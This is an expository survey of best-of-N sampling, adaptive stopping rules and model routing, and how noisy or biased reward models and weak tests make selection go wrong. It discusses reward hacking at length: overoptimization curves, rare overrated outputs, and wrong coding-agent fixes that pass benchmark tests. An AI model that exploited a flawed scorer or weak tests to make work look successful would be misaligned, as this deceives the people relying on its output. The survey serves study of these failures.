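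*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes a Bayesian approach, assuming that the scores for a prompt are normally distributed with unknown mean and variance. Its program draws three samples, updates its estimates after each further one, and stops when the expected gain from continuing falls to the cost of another sample, or at 32 samples. The program uses a precomputed table that accounts for later draws as well as the next one, because the next sample may change the estimate of how much the best score could still improve. It consults the table based on how many standard deviations the best score is above the mean, and it keeps sampling for longer when the scores are widely spread.

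The table gives accuracy averaged over three sets of maths problems, with one of the two reward models that Wan and colleagues used.

| Model | One sample | Best of 32 | BEACON | Average samples with BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 20.0% | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 89.0% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |

The correct answers were available here, so these are gains in true quality. BEACON lost at most about one percentage point of accuracy and used between a sixth and half of the samples. The savings look much larger than those of Kalayci and colleagues, but the baseline is easier to beat. Best-of-32 may be wasteful on many of these problems, and a smaller fixed N could also have come close. When Wan and colleagues set the cost so that both methods used the same number of samples on average, BEACON was still more accurate, which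 is better evidence that the stopping rule itself helps.

BEACON also tends to stop early when all the scores are low. That makes sense if the model can't produce a better answer. But if a model solves a problem once in fifty attempts, its first few samples will usually all fail, and the search may end before one succeeds.

Drawing one output at a time also makes the user wait. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, consider it impractical on servers that can generate many outputs in parallel, where halving the computation is rarely worth doubling the wait. Wan and colleagues shortened the wait by drawing outputs in batches. With batches of eight, BEACON ran 2.85 times as fast, but used 19.4 samples on average instead of 15.8 and needed 65% more memory.

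Jacobson and colleagues allow at most two batches. After the first, their method estimates the percentile u of the best output. A second batch of N outputs would raise the expected percentile by

(1 − u) − (1 − u^(N+1)) / (N+1)

At u = 0.8, the expected gain is 0.02 from a single output, as in the uniform example, and about 0.10 from eight. The method draws the second batch only if the expected gain outweighs the predicted computation and waiting time. A slow first batch usually means the server is busy, so the method then stops at a lower score. In simulations, the method matched best-of-N's scores with less combined computation and waiting time.

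### Choosing which model to ask

Companies offer many models at very different prices, and routing means sending each prompt to a suitable one. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) treats each model as a box. The router, the program that chooses the model, starts with a rough estimate of how well each model will do, based on its results on similar prompts. Opening a box takes more computation and gives a better estimate. For maths problems, for example, a small language model reads the first 20 tokens of a candidate model's reasoning and predicts whether the answer will be right.

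A router can also pick a model without obtaining the better estimate, which Weitzman's rule doesn't allow. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg (2019), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, explain that no simple ranking of boxes is optimal once Pandora may take one unopened. They prove, however, that she can always secure at least 63% of the best possible result by deciding beforehand which boxes never to open and in what order to open the others. The DeepMind router uses this idea and keeps one model unopened as a fallback. It assumes that the better estimates are normally distributed around predictions made from the rougher ones. Since a hard prompt tends to be hard for every model, the router also updates its predictions for the remaining models after opening each box.

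Fisch and colleagues measured the loss from choosing a worse model than the best one in hindsight, and added the cost of the estimates. On maths problems, the total averaged 0.105 for Pandora's rule, 0.117 for a router that used only rough estimates and 0.128 for one that always obtained better ones. With models that look up documents before answering, the totals were 0.118, 0.150 and 0.141. Pandora's rule had a smaller advantage over a simple heuristic that obtained better estimates only when the rough ones were close. The heuristic averaged 0.105 on maths and 0.128 with document lookup, though its total number of better estimates was taken from Pandora's rule. On this evidence, how often a router obtains better estimates seems to matter more than the exact order in which it obtains them.

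### When the searcher sees only a score

In McCall's job-search model and the Pandora's box problem, the searcher learns an option's value by inspecting it, but someone sampling from a language model usually sees only a proxy score for each output.

*Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) compares a large search with errors to a tiny one without them. A dating service might train an AI clone of each user, let the clones talk to each other, and match the people whose clones get on best. Liang models each person as a point with one coordinate per attribute. All candidates lie within a distance of 1 from the searcher, and the nearest is the best partner. Each clone copies its person with a random error in every attribute. Without clones, the searcher meets a few people in person and judges them correctly.

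Liang proves that some finite number of in-person meetings always beats the clones, however many candidates the service has. Two clones that match perfectly may still belong to people who differ, and adding candidates can't reduce that difference. Beating the clones takes 17 meetings with one attribute and errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, but only two with enough attributes. In a simulation with 10,000 candidates and an error variance of 0.05, the clones did better when there were few attributes, but meeting two people in person was better from about 150 attributes on.

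This result is only weak support for meeting two people, because with 150 attributes both methods are barely better than chance. By Liang's formulas, a random person is then on average 0.993 away from the searcher, and the nearer of two is 0.990 away. The result also depends on how errors add up in the model. The error on each attribute stays the same as attributes are added, but everyone must remain within a distance of 1, so people differ less on each attribute. Real differences make up about 77% of the variance between clones with one attribute, but only about 6% with 150. Liang notes that the result may not apply if a few traits determine compatibility or predict the rest. She also shows that, for a fixed number of attributes, reducing the clones' errors brings their matches arbitrarily close to perfect, which enlarging the pool can't do.

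Noise also distorts the decision about when to stop. When quality and noise are both normal, the expected gain in quality from one more draw is only the reliability, r, times the gain in score. If S is the score of a new draw and s the best so far, the right place to stop is where

c / r = E[max(S − s, 0)]

A searcher who takes the score at face value uses c instead of c/r as the cost per draw. If the reliability r is one half, she uses half the correct cost.

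The table shows the effect when true quality has a standard deviation of 1. Net quality is how far the winner's true quality exceeds the average output's, minus a search penalty of 0.1 per draw.

| Standard deviation of noise | Reliability | Draws, trusting the score | Net quality | Draws, allowing for noise | Net quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.5 | 0.90 | 5.5 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 7.2 | 0.41 | 4.2 | 0.50 |
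| 3 | 0.1 | 14.0 | −0.80 | 2.3 | 0.06 |

A searcher who trusts noisy scores mistakes their spread for real variation in quality, so she raises her standard and searches longer. She should lower her standard and stop sooner, because another draw is worth less when the scores are noisier. In the last row, she would have done better to take the first output, for a net loss of 0.1. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that BEACON's guarantee of optimality assumes an accurate reward model. The same caution applies to any stopping rule based on scores, including those that convert them to percentiles.

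If the most extreme scores are mostly errors, stopping at a threshold has an advantage over taking the maximum, because it can reach the same average percentile while selecting those outputs less often. Accepting the first output in the top fifth makes every output in that fifth five times as likely to be selected as in a single draw, whether it is at the 81st percentile or the 99.9th. Best-of-nine reaches the same average percentile but makes the very highest scorers almost nine times as likely.

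The correction from c to c/r fails if errors grow in the upper tail, because even a free draw can then lower true quality. Some recent stopping rules are meant to account for this. The rule in *Whether or Where?* (2026) stops sampling when one more sample no longer raises true value, and *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses only the scores to estimate the risk of drawing too many samples.

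## Why true quality can rise and then fall as samples increase

When a score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a larger N always gives a better winner on average. But many reward models have a hacking threshold, an amount of selection beyond which the winner's proxy score keeps rising while its true quality falls.

### Measuring the decline with a synthetic judge

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The experiment needed true quality at many values of N and for many reward models, and human judges would have been too expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and defined its "gold" score as true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the one with the higher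 gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. Best-of-N selected outputs using the smaller models' proxy scores, and the gold model measured the true quality of each selected output.

The winner's gold score rose at first and later fell. It closely followed the curve

R = d (α − βd)

where R is the gain over a single draw and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. The constants α and β differ from one proxy to another. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at exactly twice that distance. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, the way down can be very long. If the peak comes at 10 samples, the formula puts the return to the starting level at about 740 samples. If it comes at 100 samples, the return is at about five million, far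 beyond anything Gao and colleagues tested.

They chose the formula after looking at data for up to 1,000 samples, and it still predicted the gold scores well for up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. β shrank smoothly as the proxy got larger, so larger reward models allowed more selection before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. When a larger model generated the outputs, selection improved them less, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

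Independent normal noise can't make true quality fall as samples increase, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy will reward length even in answers far longer than any in that data, where the extra length no longer helps. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that one of these very long answers is selected.

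The gold model is only a model, so the experiment doesn't measure any difference between its scores and what people want. The gold and proxy models may also share errors, since both were built on the GPT-3 architecture. If they do, the proxies would look more reliable here than they would with human judges.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to test how much the amount of preference data matters. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, drew 8,192 outputs for each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached at any N. This peak grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M 57.1%. Under either of the two best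 fits, the returns to data are poor, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

Their theory gives an upper limit on the gain in true quality:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence, and p is the share of all outputs that could answer a given prompt. The K term limits what any selection of that strength can achieve. The other term reflects the limits of the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the data can at most identify the best of those. Applying the √(2 log N) formula for the maximum of N normal draws then gives the limit. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), more selection can't raise the limit. This explains why gains level off when data is scarce, but for true quality to fall, the proxy must also score worse outputs higher near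 the top.

### Selection compared with training

Gao and colleagues also optimized against the same proxies with reinforcement learning, which repeatedly updates the model toward outputs that score well. The gold score again rose and fell, but along a different curve:

R = d (α − β log d)

Reinforcement learning diverged much further from the reference model than best-of-N did to produce the same improvement or the same damage. Best-of-N always draws from the reference model, so its divergence grows like log N. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model left by the previous step, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence may be unrelated to the score, so two methods with the same divergence may not have optimized the score equally.

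The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning lagged at first, then peaked at a somewhat higher gold score than best-of-N, so these results don't show that selection is safer. The decline can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve fits methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true quality.

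Best-of-N and training differ in which outputs they can reach. If a trick for fooling the scorer is extremely rare in the reference model's outputs, best-of-N will almost never find it, but training could make it common through many small updates that each raise the score a little. The trained model would then use the trick on later prompts too, whereas best-of-N does not change the model.

A trick within reach of selection can still do plenty of harm. Wahi works through an example with only five possible outputs.

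| Output | Chance per draw | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| D | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The score is nearly accurate for the three common outputs and badly wrong for the two rare ones. A single draw has an expected true quality of 0.31. Best-of-8 reaches 0.68, because C is usually among the eight and D and E usually aren't. Best-of-100 falls to 0.29, slightly worse than a single draw, and best-of-1,000 falls to 0.10 because E is nearly always selected. Wahi also calculated a simplified form of training that shifts probability directly between the five outputs. Its true quality peaked at 0.67 and fell to 0.40 at the strongest setting.

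Scoring errors on common outputs can also lower quality. In Wahi's second version, A mistakenly gets the highest score, and the model produces A half the time. Best-of-2 then cuts expected quality from 0.31 to 0.18.

### Four patterns and at most one turning point

Khalaf and colleagues ask which shapes are possible in general. Let r(u) be the average true quality of outputs at score percentile u. The winner's percentile has density N u^(N−1), so the expected true quality of best-of-N is

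f(N) = N ∫ r(u) u^(N−1) du

with the integral running from 0 to 1. As N grows, the weight moves toward the top percentiles, and f(N) follows the shape of r(u) from left to right in a blurred form. Their theorem states that f either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. That leaves four patterns.

| Pattern | True quality as N grows |
|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises throughout |
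| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls throughout |

The theorem does not hold for some bounded measures of true quality, although Khalaf and colleagues state it for all of them. Suppose quality is 1 between the 50th and 80th percentiles and again above the 99th, and 0 everywhere else. Expected quality is then 0.31 for one draw, 0.42 for three, 0.18 for fifteen and 0.63 for a hundred, so it changes direction twice.

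The theorem does hold if r(u) itself has at most one turning point. In that case, r crosses any quality level c at most twice. Averaging r with the weights N u^(N−1) can't add crossings, a property known as variation diminishing, so f also crosses c at most twice. A curve with two turning points would cross some level three times, so f has at most one.

For an example that meets this condition, let r(u) = u − u^10. Quality rises with the score up to about the 77th percentile, then falls to zero at the very top. The integral gives

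f(N) = N/(N+1) − N/(N+10)

| N | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true quality | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Expected score percentile | 50 | 67 | 75 | 80 | 91 | 97 |

Three samples give the highest average true quality, 0.52, and ten are no better than one. Outputs at the 77th percentile have a true quality of 0.70, but best-of-N can't select for a particular percentile, so some winners rank too low and others too high.

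Khalaf and colleagues' theorem shows that true quality can decline as N grows, not that it must, although they call the result the inevitability of reward hacking. If r(u) rises all the way to the top, f(N) keeps rising with N, however inaccurate individual scores may be. They identify the pattern from the slope of r(u) at the two ends, with reward hacking when quality rises at the bottom and falls at the top. The slope at the top determines what happens for very large N, but the slope at the bottom is less useful because N starts at 1. If quality peaks at, say, the 10th percentile, the second draw may already lower expected quality.

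The shape of r(u) near the top can't be worked out from the scores alone. It requires measuring the true quality of high-scoring outputs, which are rare in a random sample. Khalaf and colleagues did this with a gold reward model, using 12,600 outputs for each of 800 prompts and small proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. With some proxies, true quality rose and then fell as N increased. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, it was best not to select at all. The single peak makes the best N easy to search for, and their tuning method, HedgeTune, relies on this.

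### The best correct answer against the best incorrect one

It is easier to see why quality can fall when problems have a definite right answer, as in mathematics. Best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, NEC) treats the scores of correct and incorrect answers as separate distributions and compares their maxima.

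With two samples, the scorer's choice matters only when one answer is right and the other wrong. Best-of-2 beats a single draw if the right answer gets the higher score in more than half of such pairs. When scores are normally distributed, this happens exactly when correct answers have the higher mean score. With enough samples, though, the top-scoring answer will almost always come from the group with the larger standard deviation, even if that group has the lower mean. Reward hacking, in which quality rises and then falls, therefore occurs when correct answers have the higher mean score but incorrect answers have the larger standard deviation.

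This combination is plausible because answers can be wrong in many ways. Some wrong answers are gibberish and score very low, while others are polished solutions with a single error and score very high.

The highest of n normal scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Setting this equal for correct answers (c) and wrong ones (w) gives the turnover point

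n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]

With a mean gap of 1, the turnover comes at about 23 samples if the spread gap is 0.4 and at about 270,000 if it is 0.2. Small errors in estimating the spreads can therefore greatly change the estimated turnover point.

The formula gives only a rough estimate of the best N. The approximation √(2 log n) is too high for small n. In the first example, the expected maxima actually meet at about 100 answers of each kind, because the best of 100 normal draws averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and 0.4 × 2.51 is about 1. At that point the winner is about as likely to be wrong as right, so the best N is smaller. In simulations with normal scores, Yano and colleagues found that the formula was still close to the best N.

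They also tested the idea on real answers to mathematics and programming problems. The data covered 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model that answered it, with 10,000 answers per pair, and six reward models scored the answers. In about 71% of cases, correct answers had a higher mean score and incorrect answers had a larger variance in scores. The opposite combination, which would make accuracy fall and then recover, occurred in 1.4% of cases.

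Even so, accuracy across all problems kept rising. The table shows the percentage of winners that were correct for four of the reward models, first for all problems and then for those where Yano and colleagues identified reward hacking.

| Reward model | All, N = 32 | All, N = 512 | All, N = 8,192 | Hacking, N = 32 | Hacking, N = 512 | Hacking, N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6 | 35.5 | 37.3 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 3.7 |
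| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 33.1 | 36.1 | 37.5 | 25.2 | 26.1 | 17.9 |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 33.5 | 37.3 | 39.5 | 15.7 | 16.1 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | 31.5 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 19.0 | 17.4 | 5.7 |

Gains on some problems can therefore mask a collapse on others when accuracy is averaged. The share of problems where accuracy collapses also seems to be well below 71%. If 71% of problems had ended at 4.9% accuracy, the remaining 29% couldn't have lifted overall accuracy to 39.5%, even with every answer right.

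A problem might meet the condition without showing a decline for at least two reasons. The turnover may lie far beyond 8,192 samples, as it does in the example with a spread gap of 0.2. And a larger variance doesn't always mean a fatter upper tail. On grade-school maths problems, most of the reward models gave scores with a longer tail at the bottom than at the top, for correct and incorrect answers alike. Very bad answers with very low scores increase the variance but are never selected as the best sample.

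### Rare, enormous errors

Errors unrelated to quality can also ruin selection if the largest ones are large enough. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the score equals true quality except that one output in a thousand gets a huge random bonus. The bonuses vary so much that the output with the largest bonus always wins, whatever its quality. Best-of-10 rarely includes an output with a bonus, and its winner averages 1.52 above the mean. Best-of-100 averages 2.27. Best-of-1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one, so its average falls to 1.19. Best-of-10,000 almost always picks one and does no better than a random draw.

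Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the score as true quality plus an independent error and look at outputs whose score exceeds some threshold. An output can pass a very high threshold because it is superb, or because it is ordinary and has an enormous error. If the error has a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, nearly all the outputs above a high enough threshold are ordinary, and their average quality falls back to that of the reference model. If the error's tail is light enough, as with normal noise, and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising without limit as the threshold rises.

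A small KL divergence doesn't prevent this in training. When errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an extremely high average score by producing a hugely overrated output on rare occasions, which barely changes its overall distribution. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score would prevent this failure. That fix doesn't carry over to best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores, so squeezing them into the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order selects the same output.

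Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Each model scored 30,000 random token strings, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores were mostly close to normally distributed, though the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger model would overrate. The highest-scoring string they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary outputs, but the chat model would practically never have produced it.

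So heavy tails don't seem to be the usual reason for the decline, at least in reward models like these. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove it. The theoretical result that quality doesn't decline when errors are light-tailed also requires errors to be independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. A scorer that rewards length makes its largest errors on the longest answers, and those may also be worse than average. This dependence can cause a decline even without heavy tails.

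### Robots that choose among possible movements

The same problem can appear when a model's outputs are robot movements. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. At each decision, the model proposes N short sequences of movements. A verifier simulates what each sequence would do over the next five control steps and scores it, giving equal weight to safety and progress on the task. The arm then carries out the highest-scoring sequence.

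Khattar and colleagues ran 60 task cases ten times each, with N between 1 and 75. They introduced one of three errors into the verifier: random noise of about 10 centimetres in the predicted positions of objects, an arm that responded too weakly to commands, or one that responded too strongly. These errors did not affect the world in which the robot acted, so the researchers could rescore every chosen movement correctly.

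| | Tasks completed safely | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, accurate verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best of 75, faulty verifiers (average) | 47.0% | 9.1% |

On average, selection still helped a little even with a faulty verifier, but most of the safety benefit was gone. Performance on some groups of tasks got worse at large N. With the over-responsive arm, safe completion on the hardest tasks near people fell from 82% at 30 samples to 70% at 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. When a robot had to hand over a soda can and the verifier misjudged positions, completion fell from 50% at 5 samples to 10% at 75.

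These cases are weak evidence on their own because Khattar and colleagues picked them after seeing the results, and the soda figures rest on ten runs at each N. When they raised the number of runs per case from 10 to 18, the decline near people reappeared, with safe completion falling from 77% to 64%. But the average predicted score in that group also fell between 30 and 75 samples, so this decline doesn't fit the usual pattern of quality falling as the score rises. A task with a frying pan fits better. Between 5 and 75 samples, the predicted score of the chosen movements rose from 0.119 to 0.196 while their correct score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. However, the robot hardly ever completed that task at any N, so its success rate had little room to fall.

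A more controlled comparison used the same saved decisions and changed only the number of candidates the verifier could choose from. The verifier considered only movements it predicted to be safe. As the number of candidates rose from 5 to 75, the number of decisions where the chosen movement was actually unsafe rose from 95 to 161. A rule that rejects every movement predicted to be dangerous can't catch these, because the verifier wrongly predicted that they were safe.

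Khattar and colleagues also tried a softer rule, which picks a candidate at random but gives higher scorers a better chance of being picked. With 75 candidates and the under-responsive arm, it raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. Safe completion rose from 47.8% to 52.2% with the over-responsive arm, but only from 44.5% to 45.8% with noisy positions. Each result uses one of four degrees of softness, and a different degree looked good for each error. Picking the best degree after seeing the results is itself selection from several noisy scores, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

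Two of these results also beat the 49.8% that best-of-75 achieved with an accurate verifier. This may be partly luck. But the accurate verifier scores only the next five steps, so its score is a proxy too, and picking the highest-scoring sample may sometimes favor movements that look good over those steps but cause trouble later.

Changing the balance between safety and progress was less reliable. Khattar and colleagues used the correct scores of saved candidates to fit new weights for each kind of error. On cases left out of the fitting, with the softer rule in use throughout, the new weights raised safe completion from 52.3% to 53.9% for the over-responsive arm, but for the under-responsive arm they lowered it from 54.2% to 48.8% and increased violations from 3.2% to 5.1%.

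## Selecting with tests that accept some wrong answers

A pass/fail test doesn't rank the answers that pass, so the usual procedure is to draw samples until one passes. Programmers often do this with unit tests. The danger is accepting a false positive, a wrong answer that passes.

### The share of accepted answers that are correct

Let p be the chance that a sample is correct, t the chance that a correct answer passes, and f the chance that a wrong answer passes. A fraction pt of all samples are correct and pass, and a fraction (1 − p)f are wrong and pass. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

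p t / (p t + (1 − p) f)

The formula doesn't include the number of draws because each new sample has the same chances as the last one, even after a rejection. An answer that passes on the hundredth draw is therefore no more likely to be correct than one that passes on the first.

Suppose a test accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right 10% of the time, a thousand samples contain 100 correct answers and 900 wrong ones, of which 45 pass. About 69% of the accepted answers are then correct. If the model is right only 1% of the time, 10 correct answers and about 50 wrong ones pass, and the share drops to 17%. The same test does much worse with a weak model or a hard task because there are many more wrong answers for each correct one. To reach 90% with the model that is right 1% of the time, the test would have to accept only about 0.1% of wrong answers.

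Most people can make only a limited number of draws. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the chance of getting a correct answer after at most N draws is the share above multiplied by the chance that at least one draw passes. The table gives the results for the example, in percent.

| Draws allowed | p = 10%: correct | p = 10%: wrong | p = 10%: nothing passes | p = 1%: correct | p = 1%: wrong | p = 1%: nothing passes |
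|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 85.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 94.1 |
| 10 | 54.6 | 24.6 | 20.9 | 7.7 | 38.1 | 54.1 |
| 100 | 69.0 | 31.0 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 83.0 | 0.2 |

Drawing more samples can lower accuracy when a reward model selects the answer. With tests that accept some wrong answers, accuracy only levels off, at least on a single task. But more samples also lead to more wrong answers and, as with the faulty login repairs, these replace failures that the user could have seen.

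Once an answer has passed, drawing more samples can't improve the odds that the selected answer is correct, so it makes sense to stop. In Iyengar's simulations of programming contests, stopping at the first passing answer saved 5% to 25% of the budget and left the success rate about the same.

Tests also reject some correct answers. Drawing more samples doesn't make up for this if wrong answers can pass, because the share of accepted answers that are correct depends on the ratio of t to f. If the tests reject half the correct answers in the first example, that share falls from 69% to 53%. If no wrong answer can pass, rejecting correct answers only increases the number of draws needed.

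### Finding a right answer and recognizing it

Much of the enthusiasm for resampling goes back to *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). Brown, Juravsky and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample was correct (the same quantity as pass@k). On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, an open model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt. On programming contest problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a much smaller model, rose from 0.02% to 7.1%.

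In both cases a solution counted as correct if it passed the tests, so the 56% includes any wrong fixes that passed. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests also gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same fix. For 35 of 122 contest problems, they rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct.

On mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues had no such tests and tried to pick the right answer by majority vote, a reward model, or a combination of the two. As the number of samples rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems for which a small Llama 3 model produced at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The share for which the best of these methods picked a right answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote fails when the right answer is rare, because it picks the most common answer.

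These right answers weren't mostly lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to easier, grade-school problems and found it sound in over 90% of cases. A better verifier could therefore have looked for sound reasoning when selecting an answer.

### Stricter tests and weaker models

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often accepted programs are wrong. They used two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, whose extended versions add many more tests. They accepted a program if it passed the original tests, and counted it as correct if it also passed the extended ones. For example, one task asks for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote one that also cut off everything after the decimal point. It passed the original tests because they used only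 whole numbers.

Programs that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some of these models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single, unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, so resampling against those tests could never match GPT-4o's accuracy. Many of the wrong programs were accepted on tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct.

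Iyengar's analysis of the same data measures f, the share of wrong answers that pass, whereas Stroebl and colleagues compare the share of passing answers that are wrong. Researchers call both quantities the false-positive rate, which can make the results seem contradictory. On the original HumanEval tests, f was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes are probably subtler, so a larger share of them pass, but it makes far fewer. If a strong model were right 85% of the time and a weak one 10%, these values of f would make 95% of the strong model's accepted answers correct and 88% of the weak model's. If f were 31% for the weak model too, only 26% of its accepted answers would be correct, so a value of f measured on one model can't safely be reused for another.

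### When wrong answers carry a cost

A program with a hidden bug can be worse than no program. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a value of 1 to a correct program, 0 to finding no program that passed the tests, and a penalty between 0 and 8 to a wrong program that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama models they plotted, even though making an attempt carried no penalty of its own. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts.

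The number of worthwhile attempts is limited because tasks differ in difficulty. Easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so most of the tasks still without an accepted answer after that are hard ones, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. On a single task, every draw has the same expected value, so one should either keep drawing until an answer passes or never start.

Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with rates based on Llama 3.1 8B. In their simplified model, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct answer per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct answer and a quarter of wrong ones, so 96% of accepted answers are correct on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones. Across all tasks, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 16% on the first attempt to 42% on the second and 58% on the third.

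| Cost of a wrong answer | Best limit on attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 |

When accepting a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a single attempt is worth 0.45 per task on average and two attempts are worth 0.47. Resampling without limit until an answer passes the tests is worth only 0.43, even though extra attempts carry no penalty.

The error rate rises much faster for some models than for others. It rose much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models than for Llama 3.1 70B, so their best limits on the number of samples were far higher when mistakes did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

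### Coding agents and better tests

These experiments used short functions and models that are now old. Coding agents, which edit whole software projects, are much stronger, but the tests used to grade them still accept many wrong answers. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that engineers had checked by hand. It used language models to write plausible but wrong fixes, then added tests to reject the ones that passed. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' 11,041 accepted fixes, or nearly 20%. The leading agent dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and fell to fifth place.

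In one problem, a program had to pass a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test used only a text password. Twenty-five fixes passed this test but failed when the password was a number.

Some of the rejected fixes may have been correct, since stricter tests can also check for things the task didn't require. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used language models for a similar audit and had two people check 15 fixes marked as false positives. One agreed on 10 and the other on 12. If Yu and colleagues were mistaken about as often, 13% to 16% of the accepted fixes would still be wrong. Resampling against the original tests would not reduce that share.

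Harder benchmarks don't necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues found weak tests about as often in a sample from the harder SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent solved only 46% of problems. This makes resampling less reliable, because p falls while f stays about the same.

Adding tests may help little if a model writes them, because a model that misreads a task may repeat the misreading in its tests. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied tasks with a false premise, using 64 candidate programs and tests written by a model. Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 did not reduce how often the selector missed an available correct program on HumanEval+, and reduced it by only 2.6 points on MBPP.

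AI judges can also make the same mistakes as each other. In data that Iyengar analyzed, a third of the wrong answers to a set of maths problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Replacing a single judgement with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate for correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, so the vote didn't help. On hard science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and the same change improved accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 samples.

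Searching for inputs on which accepted programs fail seems to work better. The audit described above turned such counterexamples into 493 new tests for 143 tasks. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) uses an AI agent to search for inputs on which candidate programs disagree, and shows that this can expose a wrong program that had passed all of a benchmark's tests.

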